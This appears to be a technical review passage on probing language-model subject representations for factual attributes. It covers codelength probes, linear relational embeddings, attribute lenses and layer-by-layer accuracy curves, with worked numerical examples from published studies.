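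A probe that learns quickly needs few bits to transmit the later blocks of labels, while one that needs most of the data to learn uses many bits on poor predictions along the way. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers took 173 kilobits to transmit the real part-of-speech labels and 302 to transmit random control labels, even though it was more accurate on the control labels, at 96.3 against 93.7 percent. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode random labels better than parts of speech. It gave the wrong order in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, while codelength gave the right order in all ten.

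Codelength separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced every ELMo layer above the embeddings with random matrices. A probe identified parts of speech with 95.7 percent accuracy from the first random layer and 97.8 percent from its trained counterpart, but the codelengths were 294 and 192 kilobits. Probes do well on random layers because these layers scramble the input without destroying its information, so "Giuseppe" and "Michael" still produce different vectors.

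An untrained copy of the model is a good control for subject probes, but the researcher has to decide what to randomize. Keeping the trained embeddings, as Voita and Titov did, shows what the trained layers add. Randomizing the embeddings as well removes everything learned in training, including the similarity between Italian names.

For a few thousand people, the blocks need different sizes. Voita and Titov started with 0.1 percent of about 950,000 words, but the same share of 1,600 people is only one or two. The baseline should also take class shares into account. With four equally likely labels, the labels for 1,600 people take 3,200 bits, but with the shares in the example, someone who ignored the vectors could send them in about 2,820. Name cues also shorten the code because they are easy to learn, so the comparison should include the codelength for the name embeddings.

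### Whether probes should be simple

The usual nonlinear probe adds one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

The function g sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features, such as two that indicate "Canadian" only when both are present.

Supporters of simple probes want to find information that is easy to access, and they worry that a complex probe will learn to compute the attribute itself. Supporters of complex probes reply that a model may store useful properties in nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in 2020 for always using the probe that performs best, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the vector contains. The two sides are partly measuring different things, because the best-performing probe estimates whether an attribute can be predicted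 from the vector at all, while a simple probe comes closer to testing whether it is easy to access.

Linear and nonlinear probes sometimes show the same pattern across layers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used both to probe models for directions and angles. The nonlinear probes were more accurate, but with both kinds, one model outperformed the other, and its accuracy rose until layer 20 and then declined. So a researcher who only wants to compare layers can often use a linear probe.

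A nonlinear probe can memorize the nationalities of people in the training set, but this doesn't help it classify held-out people. If it beats a linear probe on them by 10 points, the vectors contain a pattern that the linear probe cannot capture. That pattern could be a nonlinear encoding of nationality or a rule about combinations of first names and surnames. Training both probes on the name embeddings helps distinguish these possibilities. If the same gap appears there, names probably explain it.

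The absence of a gap is weaker evidence when there are only a few hundred people in the dataset, because a nonlinear probe may overfit and miss a pattern it could have found with more data.

A linear probe is a reasonable first choice for subject representations because its computation is similar to one the model performs. An attention head that reads the last-subject position multiplies the normalized vector by a fixed matrix. After training the linear probe, one can use a nonlinear probe to check for information it misses.

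### Athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) built a linear probe from an attention head's weights to study how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used prompts such as "Fact: Tim Duncan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about Tiger Woods and golf. They kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent.

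Researchers swapped internal vectors between prompts about athletes who play different sports and found a small number of attention heads that write the sport at the end of the prompt. They multiplied the matrix of one prominent head, in layer 16, by the output weights for the three sports, which gave a probe with one direction per sport. Applied at the subject's last token, this probe classified 98 percent of the athletes correctly. A probe made this way has no parameters to train, so it cannot overfit a training set, and it directly tests whether a particular part of the model could read the attribute.

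The same three directions, applied to earlier layers, were about 90 percent accurate by layer 6, and their accuracy had largely leveled off by layer 8. Accuracy fell only a little when the input was just the athlete's name after a start marker, so the model looks up the sport even when nothing in the prompt mentions sports.

The result would mean less if the names gave away the sport, but after layer 1, when attention has already gathered the name's tokens at the last position, a linear readout did poorly. There is also a reason why a linear probe cannot do the lookup itself. At that stage, the vector is roughly the sum of one part for the first name and another for the surname. Any linear score is then also a sum, so

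score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both play basketball. A probe that gives both a high basketball score must also give a high score to at least one of the invented athletes. Recognizing the real name combinations but not the invented ones requires nonlinear processing, which the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do here. When the team removed attention from layer 2 onwards and used only the name as input, the probe still reached 85 percent accuracy after layer 6 and 94 percent with more layers.

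The Google DeepMind team also trained ordinary logistic regression probes on athletes with two-token names. They used ten random splits per layer, each with 80 percent of the names for training and 20 percent for testing. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Part of this step came from a single neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players. Removing its variation raised the model's average loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron also responded to unrelated text on Wikipedia, such as "External" in "External Links".

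The selected athletes may include some the model did not know. If it guessed at random among the three possible values for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, about 333 guesses would be right, and a filter for correct answers would keep them. The team set the 50 percent threshold to reduce such lucky guesses. The study also covers only one model and one attribute with three values, so the figure of 90 percent at layer 6 should not be expected for attributes with hundreds of values.

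The project mainly aimed to explain how individual neurons store these facts, and it largely failed. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative but still rated the tracing of the recall process among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall. The failure doesn't weaken the probe results, which show only where the sport becomes readable, not how the MLPs compute it.

### Synthetic biographies

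Researchers can remove name cues altogether by using invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 people and drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random, so a name gives no information about the other attributes. The only dependent attribute is the city where the person works, which is determined by the employer.

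In this experiment, small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on six-sentence biographies, each about one person. In the basic version, each person has one biography, and its sentences always come in the same order, starting with the birth date. Other versions reword the biography, shuffle its sentences or repeat the full name in every sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li then placed a linear classifier on the last layer and trained it to predict each attribute from six positions in the biography. The earliest position comes after the name and a few words such as "was born on", before any attribute has appeared. The probes are only "nearly linear" because they also trained a small adjustment to the model's embeddings. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the earliest position in predicting the first token of each attribute. The last column gives the model's accuracy on written questions about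 half of the people, after further training on questions about only the other half.

| Training text | Birth city | University | Employer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 2.5 | 37.0 | 1.5 | |
| One biography | 5.9 | 38.0 | about 2 | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6 | 44.0 | 5.5 | 41 |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 58.0 | 71.5 | 97.0 | 70 |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 96.6 |

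The university baseline is high because "University" is again a common first token. With one biography per person, the probes barely beat the baselines, even though the model had memorized the training text and predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy. It could produce the employer only after reading most of the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had learned to infer the employer from the preceding details, such as the birthday and university, instead of the person's name. With varied text, the name became the only reliable clue, and the model stored the attributes there.

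The same kind of probe scored about 2 percent on one model and 99.9 percent on another. Only the training text had changed, so the probe's weights cannot explain the difference. The study is therefore unusually strong evidence that a probe can detect how a model has stored a fact.

A failed probe at the name does not prove that the model lacks the information, because the attribute may become available only after the model has read more of a familiar text. Even in models trained on varied text, one attribute can stay attached to another. With two wordings, a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, the probe found the employer at the earliest position 99.6 percent of the time but the city of work only 66.2 percent. In these biographies the city always follows the employer, so the model can infer the city from the employer.

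The text before the earliest probed position includes a few words besides the name, so Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes on the full name alone. The accuracy of these probes closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions. Both tests used the last layer, so they show whether an attribute is available near the name but not at which layer it first appears there.

When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each to training data containing only one biography per person, accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The probes indicated that the model now stored the original group's attributes more directly at their names.

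Later work supports this account. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on similar synthetic biographies and tested them on each person's facts in wordings they had not seen for that person. The models first learned how common each attribute value was, then reached a long plateau. They learned facts about individuals only after learning to connect the attribute to the name through attention. A model checkpoint from the plateau can therefore produce plausible cities and employers even though a probe finds nothing specific to the person.

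Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a reason that linear probes work so well on such models. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store R attributes for each of N subjects in vectors whose dimension grows only as R log N. In their construction, each subject's vector contains a separate block for each attribute, and a linear probe could read any block directly. Small models trained on random facts found similar solutions, with subject vectors that were approximately sums of one vector per attribute. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the model answered correctly for a new set of facts. The facts were in the subject vectors, and the MLP only selected the one that matched the relation. These subjects were single tokens, so their vectors could hold the facts from the start. For names that span several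 tokens, Ravfogel and colleagues expect the same structure to appear only in the intermediate layers.

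## Fitting a linear map from the subject to the model's answer

A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a linear map plus a constant that takes a subject representation and approximates the model's answer for one relation. It differs from a probe, which learns to predict the true label. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe trained on capitals should return Canberra, but an LRE succeeds only if it returns Sydney. The name comes from a 2001 proposal by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who represented each relation as a matrix that turns one entity's vector into another's. Hernandez and colleagues showed how to derive an LRE from a language model's computation without any training.

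### Deriving the map

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let s be the subject representation of "France" after some layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "Paris". F covers everything the later layers do, so it is not linear. But close to any one subject s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J₀(s − s₀)

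J₀ is the Jacobian of F at s₀. An expansion around France alone might fail for Japan, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight reference subjects:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

LRE(s) = βWs + b

W is the average slope, and b is the final vector minus the linear part. Each reference prompt also contains the other seven facts as examples, which makes the model more likely to give the answer. For most relations, the results level off after about five references.

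With β = 1, the map is the averaged expansion, but its output changes too little from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues found that, between pairs of subjects, the model's final vector changes 2.5 times as much as W predicts for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as much for capitals. A β above 1 compensates for this. In GPT-J, the map's average agreement with the model's answers rose from 43 percent at β = 1 to 59 percent at β = 2.25, the value they used for every relation. At β = 0, where only the constant remains, agreement was still 17 percent.

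Rohweder and colleagues apply β inside the constant as well, which splits the map into two parts:

LRE(s) = average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first part is the same for every subject, and the second depends on how the subject differs from the references. Suppose the first part gives "Berlin" a score of 5 and "Rome" a score of 4, and Italy's difference from the references adds 0.6 to "Rome" and subtracts 0.2 from "Berlin". "Berlin" then scores higher when β = 1 (4.8 to 4.6), but "Rome" scores higher when β = 2 (5.2 to 4.6). In the original formula, a larger β also amplifies whatever Italy shares with the references, because b subtracts that shared content only once. A value of β that works well in one formula may therefore work poorly in the other.

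### Faithfulness and its spread

Faithfulness measures how often the map and the model agree:

faithfulness = (subjects for which both give the same top token) / (subjects tested)

Both choose from the whole vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues tested only subjects for which GPT-J answers correctly, so the model's answer was also the true one. Rohweder and colleagues included subjects the model gets wrong, so their maps also had to reproduce its errors. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word for agreement with the true answer, so its score is closer to a probe's accuracy.

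In the original study, faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the 47 relations. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo 3 7B, from 87.5 percent for a country's capital to 7.5 percent for a person's father.

| Relation | Distinct answers | GPT-J | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of country | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Capital of country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
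| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Person's native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Currency of country | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Company that makes product | 30 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Chief executive of company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

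Rohweder and colleagues chose each map's settings on the subjects they scored, so the higher OLMo scores do not show that OLMo is more linear. Hernandez and colleagues instead chose the layer that worked best for editing answers. The ranking of relations by score is more informative than the scores themselves, and it partly carries over between models. GPT-J's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's.

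Hernandez and colleagues tried two simpler linear methods on GPT-J, and both did worse than the LRE. One added the same fixed vector to every subject, and the other was an ordinary linear regression on the same eight examples. The regression can only output mixtures of the eight answer vectors it has seen. An LRE doesn't have this limit because its Jacobians describe how the model responds to any small change in the subject, so it can produce "Tokyo" even if Japan was not among the examples.

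### The attribute lens

Once W and b exist for a relation, a researcher can apply them to any internal vector h, not just to the subjects in a test set. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens:

attribute lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(LRE(h)))

The formula is the same as the logit lens's, but with LRE(h) in place of h, so each relation has its own lens. For example, Hernandez and colleagues applied a sport lens and a university lens to the same vectors from the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a basketball player who studied at Princeton and became a senator, and each lens gave high scores to answers of its own kind. Maps derived from prompts full of examples did about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name.

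In the test where GPT-J repeats that Oslo is the capital of England, the attribute lens still extracts London from the vector at "England". In a second version, the prompt states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". The table gives the percentage of 11,891 prompts for which the true answer ranked first or in the top three.

| Prompt | Model: first | Model: top three | Lens: first | Lens: top three |
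|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2 | 41 | 54 | 71 |
| Falsehood plus instruction | 3 | 25 | 63 | 78 |

When the prompt states the falsehood twice, the true answer is among the model's own top three answers in 41 percent of cases, so one could often find it from the output probabilities without a lens. The lens adds more when the prompt contains the instruction.

### What a low score means

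A score of 7 percent for fathers could mean that the vector lacks the attribute, that it stores the attribute nonlinearly, or that hundreds of possible answers make an exact match unlikely.

Missing knowledge may explain part of OLMo's low score, because Rohweder and colleagues included people whose fathers the model can't name. It cannot explain GPT-J's score, which covers only fathers the model names correctly. The fact could still reach the answer without passing through the subject's vector at the chosen layer. For chief executives, though, two results suggest that the vector carries useful information. Edits through the inverse of the fitted map switched GPT-J's answer to a chosen chief executive in 31 percent of cases, even though the map's faithfulness was only 6 percent. Patchscopes also recovered nearly half of the chief executives from GPT-J's subject vectors, but later layers could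 have retrieved the answers.

The number of possible answers matters. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations a linear map fits worst tend to have people or companies as answers, and suggested that a single layer cannot encode so many options linearly. Rohweder and colleagues compared each relation's faithfulness with the level their entity lens predicted. Faithfulness was 38 percentage points lower than predicted for fathers, 30 for mothers and 26 for chief executives. Relations with only a few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, did better than predicted. When there are hundreds of similar names to choose from, even a small error in the map's output can select the wrong one.

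But the number of possible answers only partly explains the scores. In GPT-J, the map from products to companies scores 0.31 with only 30 possible answers, while the map from superheroes to identities scores 0.44 with 100. Fathers should also be easier to predict than their number suggests, because the score counts only the first token, and the 968 names begin with only 400 different tokens.

Nonlinear storage is therefore a plausible explanation, but a low score doesn't prove it. A nonlinear probe would be the usual test, but nearly every person has a different father, so the probe cannot learn the answers for held-out people from its training labels. It is more practical to rank only the known fathers by the map's scores. If the right name is usually in the top 20 of 968, the map recovers a good deal of information that faithfulness does not measure. If its rank is no better than chance,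 the test shows only that this map at this layer does not recover the attribute.

### What the matrix and the constant each carry

An LRE could give the right capital because W extracts the capital from the country's vector, or because W carries over general information about the country and the constant turns it into a capital. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in OLMo by keeping each relation's constant and replacing βWs, which they call the subject term, with the subject term from a different map.

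This requires two relations that share their subjects but have different answers. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, such as Australia and Turkey, and kept only those for which the model named both cities correctly. For a second pair of relations, they used the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table counts correct answers.

| Constant from | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens of same subject | Entity lens of another subject | Constant alone |
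|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

The intact capital map gets 12 of 22 countries right. It still produces 12 capitals when its subject term is replaced with the one from the largest-city map. If the subject term determined the relation, the swap would have produced largest cities. The constant alone produces no capitals, so it does not contain the answers. The constant therefore specifies the relation, and the subject term specifies the country.

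This division is incomplete. Capitals and largest cities are both cities, so their matrices may pass on much the same information. When Rohweder and colleagues took the subject term from a prompt about currencies, adding the capital constant produced only 6 capitals, and adding the largest-city constant produced only 5 largest cities. The subject term seems to depend partly on the kind of answer the relation requires. Fathers and mothers would be a stricter test, since both answers are people's names, but those maps almost never produce the right name even with their own subject terms.

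The results depended little on the choice of references with either relation's subject term. Over 500 random sets of references for the constant, the capital map averaged 10.7 correct answers with its own subject term and 9.7 with the other relation's. The entity lens was much less stable, giving from 7 to 20 correct answers out of 24 when combined with the position constant. Rohweder and colleagues chose β = 3 after inspecting an earlier version of the test that included 7 of the 22 countries and the same athletes.

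Even the intact map failed on 10 of the 22 capitals. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the LRE dataset but only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. Some wrong answers were the country's own name, as with Kazakhstan, and others were a famous related city, such as Geneva for Switzerland or Paris for Morocco.

For grammatical relations, the matrix carries much more of the relation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested Ws without the constant on GPT-J. Dropping the constant lowered faithfulness from 95 to 90 percent on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61 to 40 percent on the other relations, which included encyclopedic facts and word meanings. The matrix for plurals must therefore encode the relation as well as pass on the word.

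Xia and Kalita also tested the constant alone in Llama 7B by adding it to an unchanged subject vector. For the colors of things, this reached 45 percent, compared with 19 percent for the matrix alone and 70 percent for the full map. The full score doesn't separate the two parts, so researchers who want to know how much a map extracts from the subject should also report a score for each.

Christ and colleagues also tested how specific the maps are by applying each relation's map, including its constant, to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps reached more than 70 percent accuracy on a relation they were not fitted to. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait largely worked for one another. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or "country of", rather than distinct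 relations. But some of the overlap is an artifact of scoring. A map for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because "easiest" and "easy" can start with the same token.

So a faithful map for "food from country" is good evidence that a vector carries a country, but weak evidence that it carries the food's country of origin rather than a country linked to the food in some other way. Running the map for a similar relation on the same subjects would show how specific the result is to country of origin.

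### Training on the model's answer probabilities

Faithfulness counts only top answers, so a map gets full credit for "guitar" whether the model gave it a probability of 99 percent or 40. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, train a probe to match the model's probabilities instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a question and a short list of possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future".
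2. Run each text with the question, and save the probabilities the model gives to those answers.
3. Run the text without the question, and save the vector h at its end after some layer.
4. Train a linear probe on h to reproduce the saved probabilities.

The probe is an ordinary logistic regression, but its training minimizes the KL divergence from the model's probabilities p to the probe's probabilities q:

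loss = average over texts of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

This method doesn't need true labels. Valer and colleagues tested whole sentences rather than entities, and asked about each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. The table gives F1 scores for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The control is a probe trained on vectors shuffled between sentences.

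| Property | Agreement with model | Agreement with true label | Control's agreement with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Subjectivity | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The subjectivity results show why it matters whether a probe is trained on the model's answers or on the true labels. Llama did slightly worse at telling facts from opinions than it would have by always giving the more common label, but the probe still predicted Llama's answers well. An ordinary probe, trained on the true labels, would instead have measured whether the vector distinguishes facts from opinions.

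A probe can also match a model trivially if the model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

H is entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. If a model answers "fact" with certainty for every sentence, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If it answers "fact" with certainty for half the sentences and "opinion" with certainty for the other half, the first entropy is 1, the second is 0, and the score is 0. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.91 on subjectivity, so a close match there would mean little.

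Valer and colleagues report that LREs missed linear structure that their probe found, and came close to the probe's results only for truth. But the probe had an advantage, because it trained on roughly 6,500 to 8,000 sentences per property, while each LRE used five. The two methods also used different prompts, and Gemma strongly favored "Arabic" and "Swahili" when the LRE prompt asked for a language. The difference in time is more convincing, since an LRE took about 30 minutes for one layer and the probe took about 40 minutes for all layers.

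For subject representations, this method would suit attributes with a short list of possible answers, such as sport, continent or native language, but not an attribute like father. Nobody has shown how well it works on entities. It needs the same entity-level split and name-only comparison as any other trained probe.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) supplies the theory behind this probe. Two models can give identical probabilities for every text while arranging their vectors differently, so a linear fit might reflect only one model's arrangement. The paper proves that if one such model has this linear property, so does the other, provided the property lies in the parts of the vectors that affect the output. The proof covers only final-layer vectors and exactly equal probabilities, so it does not guarantee the same result for a middle layer.

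### Affine fits and default answers

With more than eight examples, a researcher can fit the map by regression. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fit one map per relation on 75 percent of the LRE dataset's pairs and test it on the rest. They minimize

Σ ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where sᵢ is a middle-layer vector averaged over the subject's tokens, and oᵢ is a late-layer vector averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. The last term is the same L2 penalty that linear probes use. This map aims at the true answer, not the model's. Its score is the gain in cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

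Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

Δcos is a lenient measure because it uses the unchanged subject vector as its baseline. If all fathers' names have similar vectors, a map that always returns their average could score well without identifying anyone. Lu and colleagues report a Δcos of 0.69 for fathers and 0.62 for chief executives, the two relations for which LREs almost always fail. The average answer vector would be a better baseline.

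They also fitted a second map to the model's own final vector just before the answer, which allows a faithfulness score. On held-out facts that the model answers correctly, the average over 28 relations was between 0.53 and 0.56 in four chat models. Lu and colleagues warn that such scores can be inflated when the model and the map keep returning the same default answer. Always giving the model's most common answer for the relation would have scored about 0.20. One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the remaining room the map fills:

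adjusted score = (faithfulness − default) / (1 − default)

For the chat version of Gemma 7B, this gives (0.527 − 0.198) / (1 − 0.198), or 0.41. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. If 90 percent of a relation's answers are the same, a faithfulness of 0.92 becomes an adjusted score of 0.20.

Δcos and this faithfulness score rank the relations similarly, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. But a regression can output only mixtures of the answer vectors from its training data, plus their average. For chief executives, the right answer is nearly always missing from that data, so a low score from a regression is even weaker evidence against linear storage than a low score from an LRE.

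To study made-up answers, Lu and colleagues asked four chat models about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, such as which country Tedoso Hall is in (one model answered the United States). The models made up answers more often for relations with a higher Δcos, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues did not apply their fitted maps to the invented subjects, but an attribute lens always returns some top answer, and for a highly linear relation that answer will probably look plausible. Before treating a lens reading as a stored fact, a researcher should run the same lens on invented names and check whether its answers are as confident as those for real names.

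## Plotting attribute content layer by layer

Probes, lenses and fitted maps each give a score for one layer. Repeating the measurement at every layer produces a curve, which researchers use to judge where in the network an attribute becomes readable and to choose a layer for editing or monitoring. The scores can be compared across layers only if everything except the vectors stays the same.

### Building the curve

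1. Choose the subjects, prompt and token position once, and use the same training, validation and test subjects at every layer.
2. Train a new probe at each layer, and choose its settings on the validation subjects.
3. Start the curve at layer 0, and add the scores of a name-only classifier and a shuffled-label probe to the plot.
4. Resample the test subjects to get an interval for every layer.
5. Give depth as a fraction of the network as well as a layer number.

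Each layer needs its own probe settings because vectors usually get longer with depth. If the vectors at a late layer are three times as long as at an early one, a probe needs weights a third as large to produce the same scores, and the penalty λ‖W‖² falls to a ninth. A fixed λ would therefore constrain the early probes more, and accuracy could rise with depth even if the attribute were equally easy to read at every layer. Rescaling the vectors removes most of this effect.

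For "Tim Duncan", the vector at layer 0 contains only the last token, "Duncan". Part of the rise in attribute content over the first layers will come from attention bringing in "Tim". A name-only classifier uses both words, so it is a better reference than layer 0.

The intervals come from drawing as many subjects as the test set contains, with replacement, and recomputing the whole curve. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores at each layer form the interval. All prompts about one subject should stay together in each draw because they are not independent. Two layers should be compared by the difference between their scores on the same subjects. If a probe classifies 12 of 400 people correctly only at layer 15, and 8 others only at layer 14, layer 15 is ahead by 1 percentage point. The standard error is 1.1 points, so either layer could be better.

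Expressing layers as fractions of depth helps compare models with different numbers of layers. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe on all layers together to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. At the last token of the entity's name, the probe gave the most weight to layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and to layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. The first two models have 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so these depths are 0.44 and 0.64. At the first generated token, the peaks moved to layers 16, 19 and 21. An informative layer may get little weight if it duplicates its neighbor, so these weights can't be read as accuracies.

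Another option is to plot the gain from each layer, A(ℓ) − A(ℓ−1), where A(ℓ) is the accuracy at layer ℓ. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this for a retrieval task in 18-layer models. Plotting gains makes it easy to see where accuracy changes sharply, but each gain includes the noise in two accuracies. The paper also lists the raw accuracies, which typically peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

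### Onset, peak and plateau

People often summarize a curve by the layer where an attribute "appears". That layer depends on a threshold, which the definition should state:

onset(q) = first layer where A(ℓ) ≥ B + q(M − B)

M is the highest score on the curve, and B is a baseline. An attribute counts as having appeared once its score has risen a fraction q of the way from B to M. The peak is the layer where the score is M. The plateau is the unbroken run of layers around the peak where the score is at least M − δ, for a chosen tolerance δ.

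In an invented example, a probe predicts which of five sports an athlete plays from the vectors of a 32-layer model. The test set has 400 athletes, 80 per sport, so chance accuracy is 20 percent. A classifier given only the athletes' names scores 50 percent.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 34 | 48 | 62 | 76 | 84 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 89 |

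The onset among these layers depends on both q and the baseline:

| Share of the rise (q) | Onset from chance | Onset from name-only score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | layer 2 | layer 4 |
| 50% | layer 4 | layer 6 |
| 75% | layer 6 | layer 8 |
| 90% | layer 12 | layer 12 |

The onset on the same curve could be placed anywhere from layer 2 to layer 12. The plateau covers layers 16 to 24 with a tolerance of 1 point, and layers 12 to 28 with a tolerance of 3 points. The peak is at layer 20, but the standard error there is about 1.4 points, so layers 16 and 24 could easily be as high.

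Thresholds matter this much because the curve rises gradually, as real representations also seem to. Morand and colleagues compared entity vectors in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with the outputs of each attention and MLP sublayer, and found that no single layer predominated. Zeroing one sublayer at a time affected the resulting vector only when that sublayer was in the first layer. Publishing the whole curve and giving the onset at two or three thresholds is therefore safer. Onset also differs from the sufficiency layer, which Hochman and colleagues find by fixing the subject's vector at successive layers until the model gives the right answer.

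### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, measured curves for latitude, longitude and dates in three sizes of Llama 2 and six Pythia models. At every layer, they read the vector at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression with an L2 penalty, chosen by cross-validation within the training set. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

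R² on held-out names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. The pattern was broadly the same for places and dates. The table gives results for Llama 2 70B. The two R² columns compare linear probes with nonlinear ones at 60 percent of the network's depth. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Dataset | Names | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | Error, group included | Error, group held out |
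|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (death year) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

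The error columns account for crowded regions. A place's error is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions score 0.5. The last column comes from probes trained without examples from the group being tested, such as a country or a decade.

Across all three Llama models, the nonlinear probe improved R² over the linear probe by at most 0.020. For headlines in the 7B model, it scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564, probably because it overfitted. These results are good evidence that a linear probe is enough on the plateau. But the comparison covers only one depth, so a nonlinear probe might still find locations at earlier layers than a linear one does.

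Some of the early rise may come from the names. About a quarter of the world places included a state or province in their names, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". This kept the state's name out of the last token, but attention can carry "Iowa" to that token within a layer or two. A classifier trained only on the names would show how much of the curve this explains.

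Asking for the latitude and longitude before the name made little difference to R², while putting ten random tokens there lowered it by a surprising amount. For headlines, reading the vector at an added period instead of at the last word improved the score.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probes' directions. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its value at different levels changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the date information in its representations, though only for one neuron and three prompts.

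### Telling entities apart

A model may have to work out which entity a name refers to before it can add the right attributes. "Georgia" can be a country or a US state, and one basketball team goes by both "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well vectors distinguish such entities in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and three Llama models. Their data contained about 160,000 sentences. They fed each sentence in twice and took the vector from the name in the second copy, so that it could reflect words that follow the name.

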